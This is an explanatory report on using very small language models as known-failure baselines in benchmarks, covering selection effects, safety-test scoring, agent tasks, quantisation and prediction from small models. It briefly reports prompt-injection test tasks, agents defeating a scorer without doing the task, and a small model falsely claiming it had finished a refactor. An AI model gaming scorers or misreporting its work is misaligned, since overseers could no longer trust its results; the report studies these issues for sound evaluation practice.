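A small model can beat a larger one on a sound question by guessing. On GPQA, the two weakest Qwen3 models scored 29% and 30%, not far above the guessing rate of 25%. A model that can't solve a question may still choose the same option every time it is run on that question, and on about a quarter of the questions that option will be right. If the stronger models mostly choose a plausible wrong option on one of those questions, the small model will score 20 out of 20 and the stronger ones close to zero.

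The way designers choose questions can make such reversals common. For M-GATE, professional linguists kept a sentence only if at least two models in a panel of five misjudged it. Two other linguists then checked each sentence and its label without knowing which models had failed. Half of the final sentences contain no error and are in the test because panel models wrongly flagged them. A small model that always answers "no error" would pass all of these and beat much stronger models on them, even though the labels are correct.

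The selection also affects the ranking. The panel models came out near the bottom, and Burkert and colleagues measured how much of this was due to the selection. For each family with a model on the panel, they rescored every model on the items that had qualified without relying on that family. Relative to other models, the Meta family's MCC rose by 0.11, and the DeepSeek and xAI families' by 0.07 each. The Google and OpenAI families' scores barely changed, although each family had a model on the panel. An evaluator who finds a small model ahead of a large one should therefore ask whether the designers used the large one, or another model from its family, to choose the questions.

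Sometimes a small model outscores larger ones because of what the larger ones have learned. The best-known example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The largest models of that period were generally the least truthful. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a 125-million-parameter model from the same family.

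Lin and colleagues also changed a few words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. Larger models did better on these controls, so they had not become worse at answering questions in general. They probably did worse on the original questions because they had learned more of what people write, including popular falsehoods. Being weak raised the small models' scores a little, because a vague reply counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help. Lin and colleagues had chosen some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, but the same decline appeared in model families that were not used to select questions.

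Later results showed that this pattern was not a fixed effect of size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better after it. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on eleven other tasks where larger models had done worse. Scores kept falling with size on only four of the tasks, and on six they fell and then rose.

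Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a plausible but wrong way to answer. The smallest models can't follow either the right or the wrong approach, so they guess. Medium-sized models follow the wrong one, and the largest follow the right one. If so, a very small model could beat a medium-sized one on a valid question. It is then sensible to test a stronger model before concluding that the answer key is wrong.

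### Safety tests

On most benchmarks a very small model should score badly, but on a safety test it may score well because it can't do what a harmful request asks. A good score then gives no evidence that the developers' safeguards work.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on several safety tests, including AirBench (5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies), SALAD-Bench (21,318 prompts) and a 400-prompt version of HarmBench. On AirBench and HarmBench, another language model scored each output 0 if harmful, 1 if safe and 0.5 if ambiguous. Gibberish and irrelevant replies usually belong in the ambiguous group.

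GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, gave ambiguous outputs to 69% of the AirBench prompts and 86% of the HarmBench prompts. It did so for 39% of the SALAD-Bench prompts, but Shaik and colleagues had to derive the three categories for that benchmark from another judge's estimate of how likely each output was to be unsafe. GPT-2 Small's average AirBench score of 0.59 was the fifth highest of the 26 models, above Llama 3.2 3B's 0.53. Yet the judge rated only 24% of GPT-2 Small's outputs safe, compared with 50% of the Llama model's.

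The comparison between the two models depends on what the evaluator does with the ambiguous outputs:

| Treatment of ambiguous outputs on AirBench | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half safe | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Leave out | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Count as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Leaving them out makes GPT-2 Small look even better. Its outputs were harmful 7% of the time, compared with 43% for the Llama model, because writing a usable answer to a harmful request also takes ability. Within the GPT-2 family, the share of harmful outputs rose with size, from 7% to 14%, 23% and 25%. OpenAI trained all four models only to continue text, so better safeguards are unlikely to explain the smallest one's lower share.

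Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the average score by the share of outputs that are not ambiguous. This lowers GPT-2 Small's score to 0.18 and the Llama model's to 0.49. However, a model that produced only gibberish would score zero under this formula, and so would one that complied with every harmful request. They describe the adjusted score as a diagnostic and don't claim that it measures safety. They also recommend reporting the ambiguous share separately, which makes it possible to tell these two models apart.

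Their study has no human labels, so nobody has confirmed what the ambiguous outputs contain. On the HarmBench runs of 16 models, a second judge gave the same label 75% of the time, and most disagreements were about whether an output was ambiguous. Model size doesn't fully explain the ambiguity. Parameter count correlated only weakly with it (r = −0.27, p = 0.18), while training to follow instructions was more clearly associated with fewer ambiguous outputs (r = −0.49, p = 0.011).

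### Agents that fail before they can misbehave

An agent has more ways to fail by accident, because a harmful task may take several tool calls. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network of government institutes behind the NAAIMES guide encountered this in a joint test of two models. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of runs on average, and the smaller one in about 23%.

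It is unclear how much of that gap reflects safety, because the scoring treated technical failure differently depending on the type of task. If an agent received a harmful request and its tools broke before it did anything revealing, annotators could mark the run "NA". In tasks where a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent passed if the instruction did not succeed. Some agents treated the instruction as ordinary text, which is harmless but doesn't show that they recognised the danger. In tasks that were harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages that included a password, an agent that couldn't use its tools failed the safety test.

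The same weakness could therefore be marked as a pass, a fail or "NA". Even the "NA" runs probably lowered the safety score, because the published formula divides the number of passes by the total number of tasks. The language-model judges had no "NA" option, so they had to mark such a run as a pass or a fail.

Technical failures were common. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues warn that such failures made it hard to tell whether an agent's safety behaviour would hold as its abilities improved. An agent that fails to make a fraudulent transfer because of faulty tool calls might complete it once a developer fixes them.

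They recommend measures that separate safety failures from technical ones. The French institute tried this by also asking the judge whether tool calls had failed. The answers can be used to calculate how often the agent used its tools successfully, which the original scoring could not measure.

Evaluators can also pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same tools and steps. Suppose an agent completes 30% of the harmful tasks. If it completes 90% of the harmless ones, it had the skill to complete many more of the harmful ones, and its safeguards may have stopped it. If it completes only 30% of the harmless ones, its low score on the harmful tasks is not evidence of restraint. A very small model will often complete neither kind, so evaluators can't infer from its safety score how it would behave if it were more capable. They should also record refusals on both sets, because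 a cautious model may refuse harmless tasks that resemble harmful ones, which would look like a lack of skill.

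## Which model should serve as the baseline, and how should it be run and reported?

A good baseline is weak enough to fail the tasks but strong enough to attempt them properly. A model that can't follow instructions or call a tool will fail almost anything, so its score of zero provides little information about the tasks, while a stronger model may pass them.

AgentFloor shows how narrow the range between the two can be. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored 16,542 runs by GPT-5 and open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each of AgentFloor's six tiers has five tasks and adds one new demand. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

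| Tier | FunctionGemma 0.27B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3.5 2B | Best open-weight model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without tools | 0 | 80 | 44 | 100 | 80 |
| Single tool call | 0 | 44 | 68 | 96 | 98 |
| Chain of two tools | 0 | 39 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Branching on a result | 0 | 4 | 40 | 59 | 51 |
| Combining several sources | 0 | 8 | 32 | 36 | 42 |
| Long-range planning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 |

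Qwen3 0.6B would be a good baseline for the branching tasks. The harness can run it, and it passes only 4% of branching runs, compared with 51% for GPT-5. It would be a poor baseline for chains of two tools, where it passes 39%. Qwen3.5 2B would be worse, since it does about as well as GPT-5 there. None of the small models would be much use on the planning tasks, because GPT-5 nearly always fails them too.

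Scores on the easiest tier don't reliably show which model is weaker. Qwen3.5 2B scored 44% on it and Qwen3 0.6B scored 80%, but the 2B model passed ten times as many branching runs.

Karmakar and Chatterjee count a model as reliably reaching a pass rate only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least that high. By this rule, no open-weight model reliably reached 60% on the three hardest tiers with the standard prompt and settings. However, these results date from May 2026. The intervals also reflect variation between runs and prompt wordings but not the choice of tasks, and with only five tasks per tier, a different five could give quite different scores.

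Some of the low scores have little to do with the tasks. Ministral 8B failed one planning task in all five runs because it made the right tool calls but then wrote its answer as text instead of submitting it with the required tool. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added a line to the prompt telling it to use that tool, it passed all five times. The same line did not help any of the four other models they tried. Mistral Small 24B scored 93% on single tool calls but 16% on chains of two, and they suspect an incompatible tool template is the cause.

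An evaluator can find such problems by trying several candidates on a few pilot tasks, which should not be in the benchmark. An evaluator who runs five small models on the benchmark itself and keeps one that fails has not predicted that failure.

### How quickly a known failure expires

Couch repeated his refactoring test in April 2026, in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, and again in September, in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*. He gave each model ten runs, as he had in December 2025.

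| Date | Local models | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Qwen 3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 3.1 24B | 0, 0, 0 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 9, 9 |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B, Ornith 1.5 9B | 8, 6 |
| September 2026 | LFM 2.5 2.6B, Granite 4.2 3B, Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 0, 0, 0 |

The two April models are larger than the December ones, but they use only 3 to 4 billion of their parameters for each token, which makes them fast enough to run on a laptop. The September results are more striking because an 8-billion-parameter model passed eight times, whereas nine months earlier a 14-billion-parameter model had never passed.

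Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. The 95% interval is 44% to 97% for eight passes and 26% to 88% for six, so the results don't show which of the two September models is better. But chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between eight passes and none (p < 0.001 on Fisher's exact test).

The whole series uses one task, which has been public since December, so later models may have seen it in training. Couch also switched from copies of the models hosted by other companies in December to compressed versions on his laptop in September. His reason for leaving out Qwen 3 Coder 30B changed too, from the compression it would need to how fast it would run. "Runs on a laptop" is therefore too vague a limit for a prediction.

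An evaluator can keep using an old model to check the pipeline. The downloaded file of Qwen 3 14B, for example, has not changed, so the model should still fail in the same harness. But evaluators can no longer assume that a new model of the same size will fail too.

All three models with 4 billion parameters or fewer scored zero in September, but Granite 3B's zero is the most convincing because the model clearly could use the tools. It made 68 tool calls, all to read files or update its plan, and then usually claimed to have finished the refactor. LFM made 165 calls, many with malformed arguments, and kept confusing two similar filenames. The Qwen model never called a tool, but its zero may be due to its settings. Couch had switched off its reasoning mode because, with it on, the model used up its output allowance on a short riddle.

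### One baseline or a ladder

A model ladder shows where scores start to rise, which a single baseline can't. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models on 324 planning tasks, such as filling the gaps in a course timetable without breaking cost or workload rules.

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.6% |
| 2 billion | 3.4% |
| 4 billion | 36.1% |
| 9 billion | 46.0% |
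| 27 billion | 74.7% |

Either of the two smallest models would make a good known-failure baseline, but the next size up would not, although it still counts as very small. Nearly half of the 74-point gap between the smallest and largest models occurs between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

A ladder works best when all its models come from one family, because models from different developers vary in many ways besides size. MiroThinker-mini, with 30 billion parameters, scored 10.2% on the same tasks, well below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even within a family, scores don't always rise with size. On AgentFloor's tasks that combine several sources, the Qwen3 models scored 8%, 8%, 0%, 4% and 9%, in order of size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored 42%, but nothing in the Qwen3 results suggests that size alone explains the gap.

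Small differences between neighbouring models may be noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 language models, compares the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark with how much a model's score varies during training. An evaluator using finished models can instead compare the spread with how much scores vary between repeated runs.

Running a ladder of models also costs more, and small models don't always save much money. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced about 67,000 tokens per task, compared with 19,000 for the largest model. Its full run took 3.9 hours on eight data-centre processors, not much less than the largest model's 5.2 hours. An evaluator who only wants to check a scorer can run just one or two baselines and limit the number of steps each model takes.

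### METR's very short tasks

A ladder adds models between the weak one and the strong one. METR had a different problem in its time-horizon study, where the weakest models were all at the floor, and solved it by adding easier tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They estimate the horizon h by fitting

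P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where P is the probability of passing a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. If a model fails every task, the formula alone gives no best estimate of h, because the fit keeps improving as h shrinks towards zero.

The study's main tasks took people between one minute and 30 hours, and GPT-3 failed all of them. GPT-2 accepts too little text at once to run in the agent harness, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zeros without testing it. They reasoned that even GPT-3, which was far more capable, had scored zero. This is a floor effect, since two models of very different ability had the same score.

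To measure these models, they added 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. The task writers drafted 71 tasks without seeing any model's answers and dropped those that more than one human tester failed. With the short tasks included, GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds.

Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly 25% of the time, but the formula assumes that guessing scores zero. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two models they added the short tasks to measure. The short and long tasks may also measure different things. Success rates jump at the boundary between them, and *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the study, argues that the straight-line relationship between success and the logarithm of task length looks good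 only below one minute.

Comparing two weak models requires tasks that at least one of them can pass. METR ran GPT-2 on its short tasks with a simple prompt instead of the agent harness, so those runs could not also check the harness.

### Compression and other settings

People who run models on laptops usually quantise them, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Severe quantisation can make a capable model fail. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on tool-use tasks with Polish prompts. Going from 3 bits to 2 lowered the largest model's score from 0.716 to 0.045, and the other two models' scores also collapsed. A 2-bit model's zero may therefore be due more to quantisation than to the difficulty of the tasks.

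The usual 4-bit compression is milder, but it seems more likely to harm very small models. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of whether compressed models can still define words, found that most models with at least a billion parameters were stable at a common 4-bit setting, while two of the three smaller ones lost accuracy. There is little reason to compress a 0.6-billion-parameter model anyway, since it needs only about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

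A model's behaviour can change while its final score stays steady. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit compression had little effect on coding agents' accuracy, although one model, Devstral, tried to use its tool much less often. In one case reported in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), the share of tool calls that named a non-existent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3% while the score looked unchanged. The effect of compression can also depend on the prompt. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Qwen model recovered from tool failures. Across five prompts, the result ranged from a 35-point lead for the 8-bit version to a 50-point lead for the 4-bit version.

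Reasoning settings also affect scores. On AgentFloor's chains of two tools, switching off reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's score by 12 points but lowered the 14B model's by 12. A setting may also have no effect. When Couch requested different reasoning levels from LFM, the server returned the same output each time. The strong model's setting needs the same care. In April, GPT 5.4 passed Couch's test only five times out of ten with reasoning set to minimal, and he warned against concluding that it was a bad model.

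### A procedure for running and reporting the baseline

No published standard covers known-failure baselines. The procedure below combines published results with inference, and each step states which it relies on.

1. Write down the highest score the model should get, and why. Suppose a small model passed 8% of similar pilot tasks and the benchmark has 50. It should pass about four, but a limit of four would be too strict, because chance alone would take the model over it 37% of the time. It would pass more than seven only about 4% of the time, so seven is a reasonable limit. Preregistration is an established practice, and Karmakar and Chatterjee used it to fix the margin for their main comparison. Applying it to a predicted failure is an inference.

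2. Fix the weights, quantisation, chat template, context length and sampling settings, along with the prompt and any reasoning mode. Record what the server actually did as well as what the evaluator requested. The evidence for this step is the strongest, because experiments have shown that several of these settings can change a model's score or behaviour.

3. Include easy tasks that go through the same harness and scorer. ARC Evals' guidelines support treating failure on easy tasks as a warning sign, but how many to include is a matter of judgement.

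4. Repeat the runs. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure software deployments, used one run per task and acknowledges that this can't measure variation between runs. At a temperature of zero, repeats may be near-copies, so Karmakar and Chatterjee also gave each task five different wordings. Gumaan instead made one such run per task and estimated uncertainty by resampling the tasks. The need for repeats rests on published evidence, while the number depends on how low a pass rate the evaluator wants to rule out.

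5. Classify the failures. Karmakar and Chatterjee separate invented tools, malformed calls, running out of steps and giving up early. They also distinguish agents that quit after two or more successful calls from those that barely started. GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B both passed about 60% of runs overall, but on the planning tasks GPT-5 mostly gave up, while Gemma mostly ran out of steps or invented tools. *FDE-Bench* excludes harness and connection errors from its pass rates, and rejects a model's whole evaluation if they exceed 10% of its runs. Treating a baseline the same way is an inference, but a sensible one, since a crash should not count as a successful prediction.

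6. Read every pass, even if the total is within the limit. Read some of the failures where the model claimed success too. Granite 3B usually said it had finished the refactor without editing anything, and a scorer that trusted its final message would have passed it. This step is an inference from known scoring faults. No published experiment has tested how many faults it would catch in a small model's passes.

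7. Report measures of spread and discrimination with and without the baseline, because a single failing model can inflate them. This follows from the arithmetic. The report should also give the prediction, the settings and the types of failure. For example, it might state that Qwen3 0.6B, run at 16 bits with a limit of seven passes set in advance, passed three of 50 tasks and all five easy ones, with no harness errors.

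8. Test new small models as they appear, and keep the old baseline for comparison. Couch's series is evidence that predictions based on size can fail within months, but how often to retest is a judgement. If a new model passes, the evaluator may want harder tasks. Scores on the old and new versions will then not be strictly comparable, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it updated its own tasks and slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

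## What can the baseline show about larger systems?

Evaluators run a known-failure baseline to check a benchmark, but its score usually appears in a table beside the scores of much larger models. Readers may then draw any of four inferences that rest on premises the baseline doesn't test: that a strong model has the ability named in the benchmark's title if it passes, that a task both models fail is beyond current AI, that the small model's score predicts the scores of larger ones, or that a large model with a similar score is just as incapable.

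### If the strong model passes and the small one fails, does the strong model have the ability?

Suppose a commercial model passes 60 of 100 database tasks and a very small model passes 2. An evaluator who concludes that the commercial model is good at working with databases has to assume that the tasks require that skill and that the small model failed because it lacks it. The evaluator can't tell from two scores what caused the gap, because the systems also differ in size, training data, context length, tool format and post-training.

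Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, looked for the causes of such gaps by reading 900 transcripts of agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases. The transcripts cover three models, each run 30 times on each of ten tasks. None of the models is very small, but the problem of interpretation is the same. The table shows each model's passes out of 30 on six of the tasks.

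| Task | Granite 4 Small (32B) | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a tree of directories and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Copy seven lines from a long file | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Count customers and average their ages | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from four spreadsheets | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Answer one question from a database | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from a database | 5 | 13 | 14 |

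Maverick has more than twelve times as many parameters as Granite, but it tied with Granite on two of these tasks and was one pass ahead on another. With only 30 runs each, the true gap behind a tie at 24 passes could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. Maverick also uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total parameter count exaggerates the difference between the models. Still, an evaluator who chose only these three tasks would have little reason to think the larger model was better.

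Granite passed the customer task 0 times and Maverick passed it 22 times, a gap that reflects the choice of tool and the habit of checking results at least as much as skill at data analysis. Granite read the spreadsheet and estimated the answers instead of running code to calculate them, even though it had written such code in its few passes on the other spreadsheet tasks. In 21 of its 22 passes, Maverick first guessed a column name wrongly, noticed that a result such as an average age of zero made no sense, and corrected its code.

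On the single database question, Granite began by guessing the names of tables and columns, and often failed to recover when it guessed wrong. When the prompt also told it to look up the database's structure first, Granite passed 30 times out of 30. Someone who saw only the original scores, 13 for Granite and 28 for Maverick, would have credited only Maverick with a skill that Granite could also use once told where to start.

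Tool formats can also create a gap. The harness accepted one tool call at a time, but its designers had accidentally left this rule out of the prompt. Maverick usually broke the rule at first and then adapted after seeing the error message. A weaker model with the same habit might have used up its 20 rounds and scored zero on tasks it could otherwise do.

Size may not be the main cause even when the larger model wins easily. Across the benchmark's 19 tasks, Granite scored 58.5% and DeepSeek V3.1, which is about twenty times as large, scored 92.2%. But DeepSeek V3, an earlier version with the same architecture, scored only 59.4%. Roig attributes the improvement between versions to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The comparison rules out size and architecture as reasons for that improvement, but it doesn't separate reinforcement learning from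 anything else DeepSeek changed.

### How a single family narrows the causes

Models from the same family have more of their training in common, which leaves fewer explanations for a difference in performance. The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. If the smallest fails a task and the largest passes, the evaluator can rule out the choice and amount of training text as the cause. The remaining explanations are size and the extra computation that comes with it.

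Some model families are less uniform. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes several families that it uses to study how scores change with training. In the Cerebras-GPT family, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more text. In the OLMo family, the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the two 7-billion-parameter models on 2 to 2.5 trillion. Comparing model sizes within either family therefore also means comparing different amounts of training text.

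Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. An evaluator can therefore hold the training text constant and vary the model size, or the reverse, and use the repeated runs to see how much scores vary by chance. However, even the largest of these models is too small to serve as the strong model in a comparison.

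Even with the same data and design, a smaller model may be less well tuned than a larger one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Developers who spend the same effort on tuning every size may therefore leave the smallest models further from their best. Both sizes tested are at or below the bottom of the very small range, so the effect may be much weaker between, for example, 1 and 12 billion parameters.

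Comparing models within a family can show that size caused the gap, but not which ability improved with size. To find that out, an evaluator has to change one factor and rerun the test, as the benchmark's designers did when they added the database instruction.

### If both models fail, is the task beyond current AI?

This inference needs more premises than the last one, and two scores of zero don't establish any of them. The task must be possible, the environment must work, and the scorer must accept a correct solution. The strong model must also be among the best available and have enough attempts and suitable tools.

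*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined how often these premises hold. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and the study used a frozen record of the work on its third version. The record covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, of which 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. The rest were runs of the task author's reference solution, submissions of an empty solution, or attempts by agents told to pass by any route they could find.

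Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a series of checks on each of the 125 tasks that no ordinary attempt had passed, and gave each task the label of the first check that applied.

| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults account for at least half of the ordinary failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
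| Saved evidence shows that an agent can defeat the scorer without doing the task | Passable only by a bypass | 4 |
| There is at least one reference run, and every one passes | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| None of the above | Solvability not certified | 21 |

Of the 125 tasks, 78 (62%) survived the checks as candidates for being genuinely hard, but the study did not prove that any task was. For each candidate, a solution existed, the scorer accepted it, and every agent still failed. The evidence that a solution worked was a single reference run for 53 candidates and two or more runs for the other 25.

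A task can have a zero pass rate because agents couldn't solve it or because the infrastructure failed. On iron-codex, agents failed all 33 attempts, and the median attempt used about 275,000 tokens. The reference solution passed, so the task remained a candidate. Those failures put a 95% upper bound of about 9% on the average pass rate of agents like those tested. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work, so they provide no evidence about the agents' abilities.

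A small model would probably fail all 125 tasks, so its results would not help separate the broken tasks from the difficult ones. A working reference solution does help, but the agents might still have failed at something incidental, such as installing a software package, before reaching the difficult part.

Low scores that aren't zero have the same weakness. The record includes 555 proposed tasks that the benchmark's maintainers closed without accepting. Agents passed tasks with ambiguous or incomplete instructions 17% of the time on average, and broken or unpredictable tasks 18% of the time. A well-made but difficult task could easily have the same pass rate. A language model assigned the reasons for rejection in a single pass, so individual labels may be wrong.

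Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that gives the agent a series of hints, each with a little more information, while keeping the model, harness and budget the same. If a small hint turns failure into success, the agent probably lacked context rather than ability. They did not run this experiment, but the instruction that took Granite from 13 passes to 30 works like one step of it.

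Even when a task passes every check, the evaluation shows only that particular models failed it in a particular harness by a particular date. Couch's repeated tests showed how quickly newer models can overturn such a result.

### Does the small model's score predict how larger models will do?

To predict a large model's score from small ones, an evaluator needs a stable relationship between size and score, and small-model scores precise enough to estimate the trend. Scores at the floor don't meet the second requirement, because they don't show how quickly scores rise with size.

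Zero scores from small models can fit very different predictions for larger ones. Suppose models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters both score zero on 50 tasks, and that pass rates follow an S-shaped curve as size increases. A steep curve might reach 50% at 30 billion parameters, and a shallow one at 30 trillion. With suitable slopes, each curve gives the 1.7-billion-parameter model at least a 97% chance of scoring zero. Yet for a model with 300 billion parameters, the steep curve predicts a score of 99.8% and the shallow one predicts 1.8%.

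Scores slightly above the floor may not be much more useful than floor scores for predicting how larger models perform. On AgentCE-Bench, the scores of the two smallest Qwen models did not indicate the jump at 4 billion parameters.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "emergent abilities" as ones that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly above some threshold of size or training computation. It also reports the objection that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the task. For example, if a task has 20 independent steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time passes about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step it passes 12% of attempts, and at 97% it passes 54%. Accuracy per step may therefore improve steadily while the pass rate stays near zero and then rises quickly.

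The objection doesn't cover every case. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that some apparent jumps may be real breaks in how models improve rather than artefacts of the scoring.

### What answer probabilities recover

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator with the weights can calculate how likely the model was to write the correct answer, even if it wrote something else. A common measure is

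bits per byte = −log₂(p) / b

where p is the probability of the correct answer and b is its length in bytes. Lower is better. Suppose the answer is 10 bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of one in a million scores about 2, and a model that gives it one in a thousand scores about 1. Both would almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but the second is much closer to succeeding.

*Signal and Noise*, from the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether such measures improve decisions that developers make with small models. A developer choosing between two collections of training text can train a small model on each, see which model scores higher, and use its collection for the large model. The study calculated how often the collection that produced the higher-scoring small model also produced the higher-scoring larger one. The table shows how well comparisons between models with 150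 million parameters predicted comparisons between models with 1 billion. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

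On the two mathematics benchmarks, the small models' usual scores were no better than guessing. Bits per byte added a lot of information there but little or none on MMLU and PIQA. However, the study defines a correct decision using the same measure at both sizes, so the right-hand column shows how well small models predict which large model will give the correct answers a higher probability. That model may not be the one that solves more problems.

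Magnusson and colleagues used answer probabilities from small models to predict the accuracy of large ones on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. At small sizes, these probabilities predicted at least as well as the small models' accuracy did, and better on five of the benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted about 80% of the comparisons at 1 billion parameters. Eight methods that fitted a curve through several sizes did no better than predictions from a single size for the same amount of computation.

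Some benchmarks were also more reliable than others for making decisions from small-scale results. *Signal and Noise* measured each benchmark's signal (the spread of scores between models) and noise (the fluctuation in one model's score late in training). The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in the accuracy of these decisions, though neither measure explained much alone. A known-failure baseline would not belong in this calculation because it would inflate the signal, as it does other measures of spread.

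These results come from favourable conditions. The models being ranked differed in their training text but otherwise followed the same recipe, and the larger ones had only about seven times as many parameters as the smaller ones. The study also tried to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score from models with up to 1 billion parameters. According to the institute's summary of *Signal and Noise*, the error was below 0.1% on HellaSwag and 15.7% on MBPP. By contrast, a known-failure baseline may be a thousand times smaller than a commercial model from another company and built with a different recipe.

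### Why a better measure doesn't guarantee a prediction

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2%, the most likely wrong option 1%, and the rest to text that isn't among the options. If a larger model gives the same two options 4% and 5%, it chooses the wrong one, even though it gives the correct one twice the probability that the smaller model did.

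Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that strong. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

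Agent tasks pose an additional problem because they may have thousands of correct solutions, so there is no single text whose probability an evaluator can check. To partly address this, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model being tested a worked solution from an expert or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the important steps in a worked solution.

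They used these records to rank 18 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks. They chose a combination of measures using the scores on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The average rank correlation with the models' true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a standard measure of how well models predict ordinary web text. The method could show that one failing model is closer to success than another, and evaluators can get the probabilities it needs from a known-failure baseline because the weights are open. But a ranking of existing models can't be used to predict what score a larger one will get.

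Better measures do not make every task predictable either. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and note that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity without removing it. An evaluator who wants to know how a large model performs on a benchmark will usually have to run the model on it.

### Is a large model with the same score equally incapable?

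Suppose a very small model passes 2 of 50 tasks and a large one passes 3. An evaluator who concludes that they are equally incapable is assuming that the tasks are sensitive enough to reveal a difference and that each score reflects what the model can do. The first assumption would be false if there were a floor effect, with the tasks too hard to separate the two models.

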